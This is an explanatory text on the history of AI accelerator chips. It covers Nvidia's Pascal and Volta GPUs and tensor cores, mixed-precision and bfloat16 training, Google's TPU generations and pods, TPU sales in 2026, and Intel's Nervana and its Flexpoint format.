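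The faster cores needed faster memory. On older GPU boards, separate memory chips surrounded the processor. NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) describes the replacement, high-bandwidth memory (HBM2), which stacks four DRAM dies with more than 5,000 vertical connections through each die. Four of these stacks sit on the same slice of silicon as the GPU, which allows 4,096 data wires, compared with 384 in the previous model, the M40. Each wire is slower, at 1.4 gigabits per second instead of 6, but total bandwidth rises from 288 to about 720 gigabytes per second, a 2.5-fold increase that Nvidia rounded up to 3. The P100 also checks its internal memory for errors, a feature that Google wanted but the Maxwell GPUs and the P40 lacked.

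NVLink, a new connection between chips, was meant for training on several GPUs. Usually each GPU processes its own share of a batch and calculates corrections to the weights, and then the GPUs combine their corrections before the next step. The longer this exchange takes, the less the extra GPUs speed up training. The P100 has four NVLink connections, which together carry 160 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

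Nvidia sold eight P100s in one server, the DGX-1, with deep learning software already installed. The GPUs were split into two groups of four. Each GPU used three links to reach the others in its group and a fourth to reach its counterpart in the other group, so data never had to cross more than two links. The server's peak was 170 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. AIwire's *Nvidia's Mammoth Volta GPU Aims High for AI, HPC* (2017) gives a list price of $149,000 for the V100 version, $20,000 more than the original.

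### Inside a tensor core

Nvidia announced the V100 on 10 May 2017, five weeks after Google's paper on the TPU. Several thousand engineers had worked on the V100 for several years, at a cost of about $3 billion, so it can hardly have been a response to the paper. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, a third larger than the P100, and Smith (2017), in *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*, called it the biggest GPU the factory could build. The chip has 84 processor blocks, but the V100 uses only 80, so Nvidia could also sell chips with a few defects. Each block contains 64 ordinary 32-bit cores and eight tensor cores.

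A tensor core does one calculation, which NVIDIA (2017) writes as

$$D = A \times B + C$$

All four letters stand for matrices of 4 × 4 numbers. *A* and *B* hold 16-bit numbers, and *C* and *D* can hold 32-bit ones. To find one number in *D*, the core takes a row of *A* and a column of *B*, multiplies them pair by pair, and adds the four products to the matching number in *C*. If the row is 1, 2, 0, 3, the column is 2, 1, 4, 0.5 and the number in *C* is 10, the result is

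$$10 + 1\times2 + 2\times1 + 0\times4 + 3\times0.5 = 15.5$$

The core does this for all 16 positions at once, so it completes 64 multiply-accumulates every clock cycle. Rounding occurs only in the additions. The products are exact because each 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits, so a product has at most 22, and the 32-bit format has room for 24.

Larger matrices take several operations. *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018) gives the example of multiplying two 16 × 16 matrices. The result consists of 16 blocks of 4 × 4. Each block takes four tensor-core operations, and each operation passes its running total to the next as *C*, so the whole product takes 64 operations.

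The V100 has 640 tensor cores, and its top clock rate at launch was 1.455 GHz:

$$640 \times 64 \times 2 \times 1.455 \times 10^{9} \approx 119 \times 10^{12}$$

Nvidia rounded this to 120 TFLOPS. The 5,120 ordinary cores on the same chip each do one multiply-accumulate per cycle and together reach 15 TFLOPS. Nvidia later raised the clock rate to 1.53 GHz and the two figures to 125 and 15.7 TFLOPS, but the ratio between them stayed at eight.

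According to Smith, so much arithmetic fits on the chip because each tensor core has one set of control circuits for all its multipliers, which leaves a larger share of its transistors for arithmetic than in an ordinary core. A tensor core also reads less data. Sixty-four separate multiplications need 128 input numbers, but a tensor core reads only the 32 in *A* and *B* and uses each one four times. The TPU's much larger grid saves more reads but wastes more space on padding. If a program divides the 600 × 600 matrix from Google's LSTM1 network into blocks of 16 × 16, the size that Nvidia's software offers, padding makes up less than 3% of the data, compared with 39% on the TPU.

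### Training with 16-bit numbers

Tensor cores would have been little use for training if networks could not learn with 16-bit numbers. The standard 16-bit floating-point format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Its largest value is 65,504, numbers smaller than 2<sup>−24</sup> (about 0.00000006) become zero, and neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. In October 2017, *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Baidu and Nvidia, showed how to train in this format without losing accuracy. The method does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but uses 32 bits where rounding would do harm.

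One such point is the weight update, where small corrections can vanish just as they do with 8-bit integers. If a 16-bit weight is 1 and every training step should add 0.0001, the weight never changes. The method keeps a master copy of all weights in 32 bits, adds the corrections there, and makes a fresh 16-bit copy for the next forward and backward pass. After five steps the master weight is 1.0005, and the 16-bit copy moves to its next value, about 1.001. In a network for recognising spoken Mandarin, the master copy eliminated an 80% loss of accuracy relative to 32-bit training. The extra copy takes up memory, but most of the memory used in training holds the outputs of the layers, which need only 16 bits, so the total still falls by roughly half.

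The gradients, which measure how much each weight and each neuron's output contributed to the error, can also be too small for the format. In Multibox SSD, a network that finds objects in pictures, gradients between 2<sup>−27</sup> and 2<sup>−24</sup> mattered for learning, but the 16-bit format turned them into zeros, and training failed. Much of the format's range for larger numbers was unused. Loss scaling moves the gradients into that range. The loss is the number that expresses the network's total error, and multiplying it by 8 before the backward pass makes every gradient eight times as large. A gradient of 2<sup>−26</sup> becomes 2<sup>−23</sup>, which the format can hold. The program divides the gradients by 8 before it updates the master weights. Many networks needed no scaling, and others worked with factors of up to about 32,000. Later software finds the factor automatically by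 raising it until a number overflows, then skipping that step and lowering the factor.

Long sums can also go wrong in 16-bit arithmetic. Above 2,048, neighbouring 16-bit values are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and a long sum of small products stops growing. Some networks were less accurate unless the running totals had 32 bits. The V100's tensor cores could add 16-bit products to a 32-bit total, which earlier GPUs such as the P100 could not do.

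| Network | Measure | 32-bit training | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | images classified correctly | 56.77% | 56.93% |
| ResNet-50 | images classified correctly | 75.92% | 76.04% |
| Multibox SSD | precision in finding objects | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, English | wrong characters | 2.20% | 1.99% |
| DeepSpeech 2, Mandarin | wrong characters | 15.82% | 15.01% |

Mixed precision does slightly better in every row, but the image results are best treated as ties, since two runs of the same network with the same settings can also differ noticeably. The speech results are less direct evidence for the V100, because Narang and colleagues imitated its arithmetic on older GPUs. The largest of these networks had 215 million weights, so it was not yet known whether the method would work for much bigger ones.

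Mixed precision is still standard in 2026, usually with bfloat16. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that bfloat16 covers the same range as 32-bit numbers and so needs no loss scaling. But it has fewer digits, which makes small corrections even easier to lose, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends 32-bit master weights, especially for long training runs.

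### A twelvefold peak and a threefold gain

Nvidia advertised the V100 as having up to 12 times the P100's peak speed for training. The tensor cores contributed a factor of 8, and more ordinary cores and a slightly faster clock contributed a factor of 1.5. But Nvidia compared the V100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic with the P100's in 32-bit arithmetic. The V100's peak was six times the P100's when both used 16-bit arithmetic.

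Measured gains were smaller still. In *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision*, Markidis, Chien and colleagues (2018) reached 83 of the possible 125 TFLOPS when multiplying large matrices, about seven times the speed of 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. For many small matrices, a simple program they wrote reached only 4 TFLOPS. Nvidia reported that the V100 multiplied matrices more than nine times as fast as the P100, but that training and inference as a whole were three times as fast.

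Other tests compared mixed precision with ordinary 32-bit training on the same hardware. In *Mixed-Precision Training for NLP and Speech Recognition with OpenSeq2Seq*, Kuchaiev, Ginsburg and colleagues at Nvidia (2018) found that mixed precision made training 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast for translation networks, 3.6 times for speech recognition and 1.6 times for speech synthesis. The gain was generally greater with larger batches. *Performance Analysis of Deep Learning Workloads on Leading-edge Systems* (2019) reports that training the image network ResNet-50 was slightly more than twice as fast, but only 1.7 times as fast when 16 GPUs worked together. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that training is about 2 times as fast for image networks and up to 4 times for language models. All these gains are well below the eightfold difference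 in peak speed.

Amdahl's law explains most of the shortfall. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 75% of the training time on ordinary cores, and tensor cores do it eight times as fast. The multiplication then takes about 9% of the original time, but the other 25% remains, so training as a whole is only 2.9 times as fast.

The remaining work consists of steps such as activation functions, which do little arithmetic on each number but still have to read it from memory and write it back. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) examined one layer of Google's language model BERT. Matrix multiplications and similar operations made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time, so even infinitely fast tensor cores would have made that layer only about 2.6 times as fast.

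Memory also limits the matrix multiplications themselves. The V100's memory delivers 900 gigabytes per second, only about 25 percent more than the P100's, although Nvidia said that a better memory controller raised the gain in usable bandwidth to 50 percent. At peak speed, the tensor cores do about 69 multiply-accumulates in the time it takes to fetch one byte. With two-byte weights, a fully connected layer therefore needs batches of about 140 examples to keep the tensor cores busy. On the P100, with 32-bit arithmetic and four-byte weights, about 29 examples were enough. *The NVIDIA Titan V Deep Learning Deep Dive* (Oh, 2018) likewise concluded that memory bandwidth remained a problem despite the smaller number format.

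### Why existing code kept running

A threefold gain was still attractive, because Nvidia's customers could get it with little work. CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, was about ten years old by 2017. Most researchers used it indirectly, through frameworks such as TensorFlow or Caffe2, which pass the heavy calculations to Nvidia's libraries. The cuBLAS library multiplies matrices, and cuDNN handles the layers of neural networks. Nvidia rewrote these libraries for the V100 and worked with the developers of the frameworks. In Kuchaiev and colleagues' software, a user could then turn on mixed precision by changing one word in a settings file.

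CUDA also hid large changes in the hardware. Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia told AIwire that the V100 had a "completely different instruction set" from the P100. This would have been a serious problem for anyone who programmed the chip directly, but CUDA users could leave the translation to Nvidia's software. Old programs did not automatically run eight times faster, because a network that still used 32-bit numbers ran on the V100's ordinary cores, whose peak was about 1.5 times the P100's. Programming the tensor cores directly was harder, and Markidis and colleagues note that Nvidia offered this only as a preview and did not promise that such programs would work with later versions of CUDA. Oh found the tensor cores "rather inflexible" and doubted that they could have succeeded without cuDNN.

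The rest of the chip remained a full GPU. It could do 7.8 TFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, and the US Department of Energy chose it for the supercomputers Summit and Sierra. *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* (Feldman, 2017) also lists Amazon, Baidu, Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent among the early customers. Nvidia could therefore spread the $3 billion over several markets. In its V100 white paper, NVIDIA (2017) also argued that a programmable chip let researchers try new algorithms quickly. This mattered because the field was changing fast. The V100 could run BERT, which appeared more than a year after the chip was announced and had a design that Nvidia's engineers could not have planned for.

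Competitors eventually matched the hardware. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the V100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic was 5.1 times that of AMD's best GPU in 2017. AMD added matrix units in 2020 and Intel in 2022, and by 2025 AMD's best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's by this measure. Nvidia still had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of its success to CUDA and its libraries. This is a judgement, since they did not test the software, but Nvidia lost its lead in peak speed without a corresponding loss of customers, which supports their view.

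### From Volta to Vera Rubin

Nvidia's current generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in the summer of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that it would account for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter. The main product is now a cabinet with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, rather than a card or an eight-GPU server. By December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 of these cabinets a month, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Each GPU has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, twice as many as the P100.

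Since 2017, Nvidia has added many more number formats to its tensor cores, including 8-bit integers, bfloat16 and, in 2020, TF32, which lets programs with 32-bit data use tensor cores at reduced precision. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed. The Blackwell generation of 2024 introduced 6-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so small groups of numbers share a scaling factor, much as all gradients do in loss scaling.

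Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs changed from 2007 to 2025. They calculated growth rates for all the GPUs and separately for the fastest model of each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time | Growth per year, fastest GPUs | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 62.3% | 1.4 years | 68.7% | 1.3 years |
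| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.3 years | 29.8% | 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years | 29.6% | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.0 years | 22.7% | 3.4 years |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 years | 8.6% | 8.5 years |

Speed has thus grown far faster than memory bandwidth, and keeping tensor cores busy, already difficult on the V100, has become harder with almost every generation. Because prices also rose, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by about 41% a year across all GPUs, compared with 62% for speed alone.

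These are theoretical peaks, and part of the growth came from steps that Nvidia cannot repeat. GPUs before the P100 had no fast 16-bit arithmetic, so the study uses their 32-bit speed instead. The switch to 16 bits and the addition of tensor cores together raised peak speed roughly tenfold, or about 14% a year over 18 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular estimate of GPU progress, for comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which gives a rate nearly twice theirs.

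The same caution applies to Nvidia's claims for Vera Rubin. In *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, Hsiao (2026) reports that the system produces about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per megawatt as its predecessor, Grace Blackwell. In the study, 16-bit speed per watt grew by 55% a year among the fastest GPUs, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes more than five years. Most of the claimed improvement therefore probably comes from other sources, such as faster memory and links, smaller number formats, better software and the choice of test.

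Nvidia's GPUs have also become less general. Their 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, because Nvidia now gives most of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. In 2025 AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in 64-bit calculations, the kind the Department of Energy had bought the V100 to do.

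## Google's second TPU: training on hundreds of linked chips

A week after Nvidia announced the V100, Google presented a second TPU that could train networks as well as run them. Google said that each "device" ran at 180 TFLOPS and that the 64 devices in a pod could all work on one network. Work on this TPU, called TPU v2, had begun in 2014, before the first TPU entered service. A single TPU v2 chip would have taken between 2 and 16 months to train one of the networks behind Google's products, so the designers planned a supercomputer from the start rather than a card to add to existing servers.

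### Why training is harder than inference

The backward pass more than triples the arithmetic and needs far more memory. Calculating how much a weight contributed to the error requires the input that weight received during the forward pass. The chip must therefore store every layer's outputs, for every example in the batch, until the backward pass has used them. These outputs can take up ten times as much memory as the weights. During inference, a chip can discard each layer's outputs as soon as the next layer has read them, which is why a 24 MiB buffer was enough for the first TPU.

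The weights also change at every step, often by amounts too small for the first TPU's 8-bit integers to represent. Many training methods store extra numbers for each weight, such as a running average of its past corrections, and the chip has to update these too.

Inference is easy to spread over many chips because each request is independent. A company with twice as many users can install twice as many chips, and the chips don't need to communicate with each other. But chips that train one network together must synchronize their weights after every step, and a step may take only a fraction of a second.

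Training methods were also changing quickly. Early in 2015, halfway through the design of TPU v2, researchers introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network so that across a batch they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. It made training up to 14 times faster, so a chip that handled it badly would have been obsolete by the time it was released. Because batch normalisation needs arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, Google's engineers widened a separate unit they had planned, from 128 numbers at once to 128 × 8, and added a circuit for inverse square roots.

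### The new chip

TPU v2 still multiplies matrices in systolic arrays, but it has two of 128 × 128 cells instead of one of 256 × 256. Numbers enter and leave an array along its edges, while the multiplying happens over its whole area, so doubling the sides gives four times the arithmetic for twice the traffic. But narrow layers leave more of a large array idle, as happened with CNN1 on the first TPU. In simulations of convolutional networks, a single 256 × 256 array did useful work at 22 to 30% of its peak rate. Four 128 × 128 arrays, which have the same number of cells and need about the same chip area, reached 37 to 48%. Sixteen 64 × 64 arrays did only slightly better and needed more space for wiring.

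The clock still ran at 700 million cycles per second, so the peak speed was

$$2 \times 128 \times 128 \times 2 \times 700 \times 10^{6} \approx 46 \times 10^{12}$$

operations per second, which Google rounded down to 45 TFLOPS. That is half the first TPU's 92 TOPS, though in floating point instead of 8-bit integers.

The memory improved much more. Google replaced the ordinary DRAM with 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type that Nvidia had used in the P100, which delivered about 600 gigabytes per second, compared with 34 on the first TPU. With two-byte weights, a fully connected layer now needed batches of about 76 examples to keep the arrays busy, instead of 1,350. Because of the faster memory, LSTM0, one of Google's old inference networks, ran 5.6 times as fast on TPU v2 as on its predecessor at the same batch size, even though the new chip had half the peak speed. The response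 time fell from 122 to 44 milliseconds.

### Bfloat16, bit by bit

The arrays multiply numbers in bfloat16, which Google's AI researchers invented. The table shows how it divides its 16 bits.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between values just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 0.0000001 |
| Standard 16-bit | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
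| Bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 0.008 |

The number 100,000, for example, is about 1.526 × 2<sup>16</sup>. Both formats add a constant to the exponent before storing it, so that the stored value is never negative. In the standard 16-bit format the constant is 15, so the stored exponent would be 16 + 15 = 31. That is the highest value five bits can hold, and the format reserves it for infinity and invalid results, so 100,000 overflows.

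In bfloat16 the constant is 127, so the stored exponent is 143, or 10001111 in binary. The seven fraction bits hold the part after the decimal point in steps of 1/128. The nearest value to 0.526 is 67/128, and 67 is 1000011 in binary. With a 0 for the positive sign, the complete number is

$$0\;\;10001111\;\;1000011 = \left(1+\tfrac{67}{128}\right)\times 2^{16} = 99{,}840$$

The result is off by 0.16%. The next possible value is 100,352, so bfloat16 cannot represent anything in between.

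Before building the arrays, Google's engineers tested how much precision training needed. Cutting the fraction of the inputs from 23 bits to 7 did no harm, but a 5-bit exponent made some calculations fail. Like Nvidia's tensor cores, TPU v2 adds the products in 32 bits, and nearly all its other arithmetic is in 32 bits too. Bfloat16 keeps the 8-bit exponent of the 32-bit format, so conversion only shortens the fraction, and programmers could do without loss scaling. Intel and the chip designer Arm later adopted bfloat16.

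### From one chip to a pod

Google mounted four chips on a module and connected 64 modules to form a pod of 256 chips:

$$4 \times 45 = 180 \text{ TFLOPS}, \qquad 64 \times 180 = 11{,}520 \text{ TFLOPS} \approx 11.5 \text{ petaflops}$$

Google did not mention at first that a "device" held four chips. Feldman (2017), in *Google Reveals Major Upgrade and Expanded Role for TPU*, took the device for a single chip and wrote that it had overtaken the V100's 120 TFLOPS, if both companies were counting the same kind of operation. The V100's peak was actually 2.7 times that of a single TPU chip. But Feldman was right that the designs were converging. Nvidia had put something like the TPU's matrix unit into a GPU, and Google had given the TPU the floating-point arithmetic of a GPU.

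The pod differed from a cluster of GPU servers mainly in how its chips were connected. Each chip had four links, one to each neighbour in a grid of 16 × 16 chips. The grid wrapped around at its edges, so a chip at the right end of a row was linked to the one at the left end, and no two chips were more than 16 links apart. Each link carried 496 gigabits per second in each direction. The circuits for these links took up only 13% of the chip, because they served one predictable pattern of traffic.

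That pattern is called all-reduce: the chips add up their corrections, and each receives the total. If four chips working on different examples calculate corrections of 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2 for the same weight, the sum is 0.4 and the average is 0.1. Each chip adds 0.1 to its own copy of the weight, so the copies remain identical. A network with 100 million weights and four bytes per correction produces 400 megabytes of corrections per chip at every step. Sending that much data once takes about 6 milliseconds over one TPU link and 32 milliseconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second network port, which several chips would share in a typical cluster.

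Fast links also changed how models were trained. The large clusters of 2014 often trained asynchronously. Each machine fetched the weights from central servers, calculated corrections and sent them back whenever it was ready. No machine had to wait for a slower one, but many corrections were based on weights that others had already changed, and the central servers became a bottleneck. In a pod, all the chips finish each step together. This works only if no chip or message is much slower than the rest, which is easier to ensure with dedicated hardware than in a shared cluster.

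Only a limited number of chips can usefully divide a batch. Researchers later found that doubling the batch size halved the number of training steps, without loss of accuracy, for batches of roughly 256 to 8,192 examples. Beyond a certain size, which varies between networks, larger batches help less and eventually not at all. A batch of 8,192 gives each of 256 chips only 32 examples, which is enough for convolutional layers but less than half of the 76 that a fully connected layer needs.

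### What the measurements showed

In May 2017, Google said that a large translation network that had taken a full day to train on 32 of the best GPUs on the market reached the same accuracy "in an afternoon" on an eighth of a pod, or 32 TPU chips. If an afternoon means six hours, each TPU chip was about four times as fast as each GPU. Google did not name the GPU, but the V100 was not yet on sale. If Google used P100s running in 32-bit arithmetic, the ratio of peak speeds was also about four, and most of the gain may have come from the difference in number format.

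Google's engineers later published much more detailed results for TPU v2 and its 2018 successor, TPU v3. The newer chip had twice as many arrays and a clock about 1.35 times as fast, which raised its peak to 123 TFLOPS. Its memory and links improved by only 1.35 times, and it needed liquid cooling. It was 2.7 times as fast as TPU v2 in theory and 1.8 times as fast in practice.

MLPerf is an industry benchmark in which companies train the same networks to the same accuracy. On the five networks for which both Google and Nvidia had submitted results in May 2019, Nvidia's V100 was on average 1.9 times as fast as TPU v2 and about as fast as TPU v3. On Google's own production networks, the V100 was only 0.4 times as fast as TPU v2, mostly because of software. Google's programmers used TPUs every day and had never added loss scaling for GPUs, so the V100 ran these networks in 32-bit arithmetic,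 at an eighth of its peak speed. MLPerf is the fairer test of the hardware because each company tuned its own entry.

Matching the V100's speed was a good result for TPU v3. Even after adjusting for the V100's newer manufacturing process, its die was more than twice as large, and a 16-chip V100 system used 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power as a 16-chip TPU v3 system. Google also charged 1.6 to 2.9 times as much to rent a V100, but this is weaker evidence because Google set both prices.

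The pods had a larger advantage when many chips worked together. Google trained six production networks on 1,024 TPU v3 chips. Three reached 99% of the ideal speed, 1,024 times that of a single chip, and one reached 96%. The other two reached only 40% and 14%. Both relied on embeddings, large tables in which the network looks up a list of numbers for each word or product. Looking up entries scattered across many chips takes little arithmetic but creates a lot of irregular traffic between them, so adding matrix units hardly helps.

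Measured scaling also depended on the rules of the test. On the image network ResNet-50, 1,024 TPU v3 chips achieved 77% of perfect scaling by the usual measure, but 52% under MLPerf's rules, which require frequent accuracy checks and count the time they take. Nvidia reached 41% with 1,536 V100s, though the larger number of chips explains part of that gap. ResNet-50 is small by Google's standards, and a similar production network scaled much better because Google had far more images to train it on.

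One of the production networks, the game-playing program AlphaZero, ran at 70% of the pod's peak speed, whereas the first TPU had averaged 23% on its six networks. Better software contributed to such results, including a compiler called XLA, which divides a TensorFlow program's work among the chips and plans every memory transfer in advance. XLA also merges successive steps, so that an activation function can work on sums before they go to memory. This made programs 1.8 to 6.3 times as fast on TPU v2. In the six months between two rounds of the MLPerf benchmark, the median speed on existing hardware rose by a factor of 2.1 for TPUs and 1.3 for GPUs.

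The design also worked for the transformer, a type of network its engineers had not known about. Researchers published the transformer, now the basis of most language models, in 2017, the year Google put TPU v2 into service. By April 2019, transformers accounted for as much of the training on Google's TPUs as recurrent networks, the older family that includes LSTMs. Transformers consist largely of matrix multiplications, so they suited the chip without any change to the hardware.

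### Renting a TPU

Google kept the first TPU for itself but offered the second to customers through its cloud service as the Cloud TPU. It also promised researchers free use of 1,000 of them. Rentals began in February 2018 with a public test version. Google said in the announcement that a full pod could train ResNet-50 or a transformer in under 30 minutes, instead of most of a day (insideHPC, *google cloud tpu machine learning accelerators now beta*, 2018). At first customers could rent only single modules, but Google later opened whole pods to them (Google Cloud, *Google's scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods*).

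Google Cloud calculated that a pod trained ResNet-50 27 times as fast as a rented machine with eight V100s, for almost 40% less money. The pod had 32 times as many chips, so each of its chips did about 84% as much work as a V100. The same figures imply that Google charged about half as much per hour for a TPU v2 chip as for a V100 and its share of the server.

### Later generations

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, announced in April 2025, comes in pods of up to 9,216 chips with a combined peak of 42.5 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). That is about 3,700 times the peak of the 2017 pod. The largest Ironwood pod has 36 times as many chips, and each is about 100 times as fast, although roughly a factor of two in that speedup comes from switching to 8-bit floating point.

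In April 2026 Google introduced separate chips for training and inference, TPU 8t and TPU 8i. Vahdat says Google had foreseen growing demand for inference several years earlier. He adds that AI agents, which work through many steps and often exchange messages with one another, multiply even small delays. Each chip can still do both jobs. The last column of the table gives the batch size at which a fully connected layer could keep the matrix units busy, calculated from peak speed and memory bandwidth with weights in the format shown.

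| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Number format | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips per pod | Batch size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 2015 | 92 | 8-bit integer | 34 | none | 1,350 |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 45 | bfloat16 | 600 | 256 | 76 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | bfloat16 | 900 | 1,024 | 137 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 4,614 | 8-bit floating point | 7,370 | 9,216 | 310 |
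| TPU 8t | 2026 | 12,600 | 4-bit floating point | 6,528 | 9,600 | 480 |
| TPU 8i | 2026 | 10,100 | 4-bit floating point | 8,601 | 1,152 | 290 |

TPU 8i has less computing power but more bandwidth than TPU 8t, so it can work efficiently with smaller batches, which matters when users are waiting. It also has 384 MB of on-chip memory and a new pattern of links that more than halves the longest path between two chips. TPU 8t has larger pods, which Google advertises as having nearly three times the computing power of an Ironwood pod, but this compares 4-bit speed with 8-bit speed. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, as it usually does, the gain at equal precision is about 1.4 times.

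Vahdat promised that both chips would be generally available before the end of 2026. In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed them as "coming soon", along with two versions announced that month: TPU 8i Max, which has twice the computing power and memory bandwidth of TPU 8i, and TPU 8tx, which is meant for companies and governments with confidential data.

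### Google starts selling TPUs

For eight years, outsiders could generally use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. In 2026 Google also began to sell complete TPU systems for customers' own data centres. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July that a hardware business was starting to emerge. By October Google had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026). The cloud division's quarterly revenue had doubled to $30.7 billion, and Google called TPU sales "a meaningful contributor" to that growth without giving a figure.

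The largest known outside customer is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reviews the contracts Anthropic disclosed before its stock-market listing and links about $400 billion of its spending plans to TPUs. Of this, Anthropic has committed $161.2 billion to five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google. Another $114.5 billion will go to Google's cloud service, but the filing does not state how much of that is for TPUs. The remaining $125 to $150 billion is an estimate of what Anthropic might spend between 2028 and 2031. By comparison, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's entire computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion.

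Meta runs TPUs in its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. The trading firm Citadel Securities is a smaller customer, and Google says Citadel's research programs run two to four times as fast on Ironwood and cost 30% less. Oracle plans to rent out TPU 8t and 8i from 2027, which would make it the first large cloud company besides Google to do so.

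OpenAI, for years one of Nvidia's most important customers, may be the next to buy TPUs. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported the plan in October 2026, citing one unnamed person who did not know the terms. Both companies declined to comment, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), but Parekh points to an OpenAI job advertisement for an engineer to adapt its best models to TPUs. Any purchase would add to OpenAI's Nvidia hardware rather than replace it. Nvidia's chief executive said in August that OpenAI had committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by 2030, including those already installed.

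## Intel, Microsoft, the phone makers and the start-ups

Google built its chips for its own services and Nvidia sold to customers who already used its GPUs, but Intel had neither advantage. In November 2016 Intel claimed that its products powered 97% of the data-centre servers running AI, but most of these products were ordinary CPUs, and researchers who wanted to train large networks added Nvidia's GPUs. That August it had bought Nervana Systems, a two-year-old Californian company with about 48 employees that was designing a training chip. Intel did not disclose the price. HotHardware's *Intel Sharpens AI Skills With $400 Million Purchase Of Nervana* attributes the usual figure of $408 million to an unnamed source of the news site Recode, and other reports give the price only as more than $350 million.

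### One exponent for a whole tensor

Nervana's first chip used an unusual number format called Flexpoint, a compromise between integers and floating point (Köster, Webb and colleagues, *Flexpoint*, 2017). Flexpoint stores the numbers in a tensor as 16-bit integers that share a single 5-bit exponent. To multiply two tensors, the chip multiplies the integers and adds the two exponents once, so nearly all the work is integer arithmetic.

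The difficulty is that the chip needs the exponent of the result before it has calculated the result. If it waited, it would have to hold every number in a longer format first, which would cancel most of the saving. Nervana's software therefore predicted the exponent. For each tensor it recorded the largest value in each of the last 16 training steps, and then estimated how large the next values might be:

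$$\text{expected maximum} \approx 2 \times (\text{largest recent value} + 3 \times \text{standard deviation})$$

Suppose the largest recent value is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The expected maximum is then 6.6, and the next power of two is 8. The 16-bit integers cover the range from −8 to 8 in steps of 1/4,096, so the chip stores 3 as 12,288 and −1.25 as −5,120. A value of 0.0001 becomes 0. If a value of 9 appears, it overflows, and the software doubles the range and starts a new record. The safety margin reduces precision. Köster and colleagues plot one example in which the numbers used only 13 of their 16 bits.

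Flexpoint worked in simulation. Köster and colleagues trained AlexNet, a 110-layer image network and a network that generates pictures of bedrooms, and all three learned as well as they did with 32-bit numbers. Standard 16-bit floating point did clearly worse under the same settings. But the 16-bit tests apparently used neither loss scaling nor 32-bit master weights, the techniques Baidu and Nvidia had used to solve the problem two months earlier. The simulation ran on Nvidia GPUs, which converted the integers to 32-bit numbers for every calculation, so it could not measure how much faster a Flexpoint chip would be.

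### Three years of postponements

Asked early in 2016 what would happen if Intel entered the market for deep-learning chips, Nervana's chief executive, Naveen Rao, said, "They would be unstoppable," according to MIT Technology Review's *Intel Buys a Startup to Catch Up in Deep Learning* (2016). After Intel bought Nervana, he said that it would finish its chip that year and offer it through the cloud in early 2017. Nervana claimed that one chip could do the work of ten GPUs. In November Intel moved the date for important customers to late 2017. It also promised to make training up to 100 times faster than on GPUs within three years.

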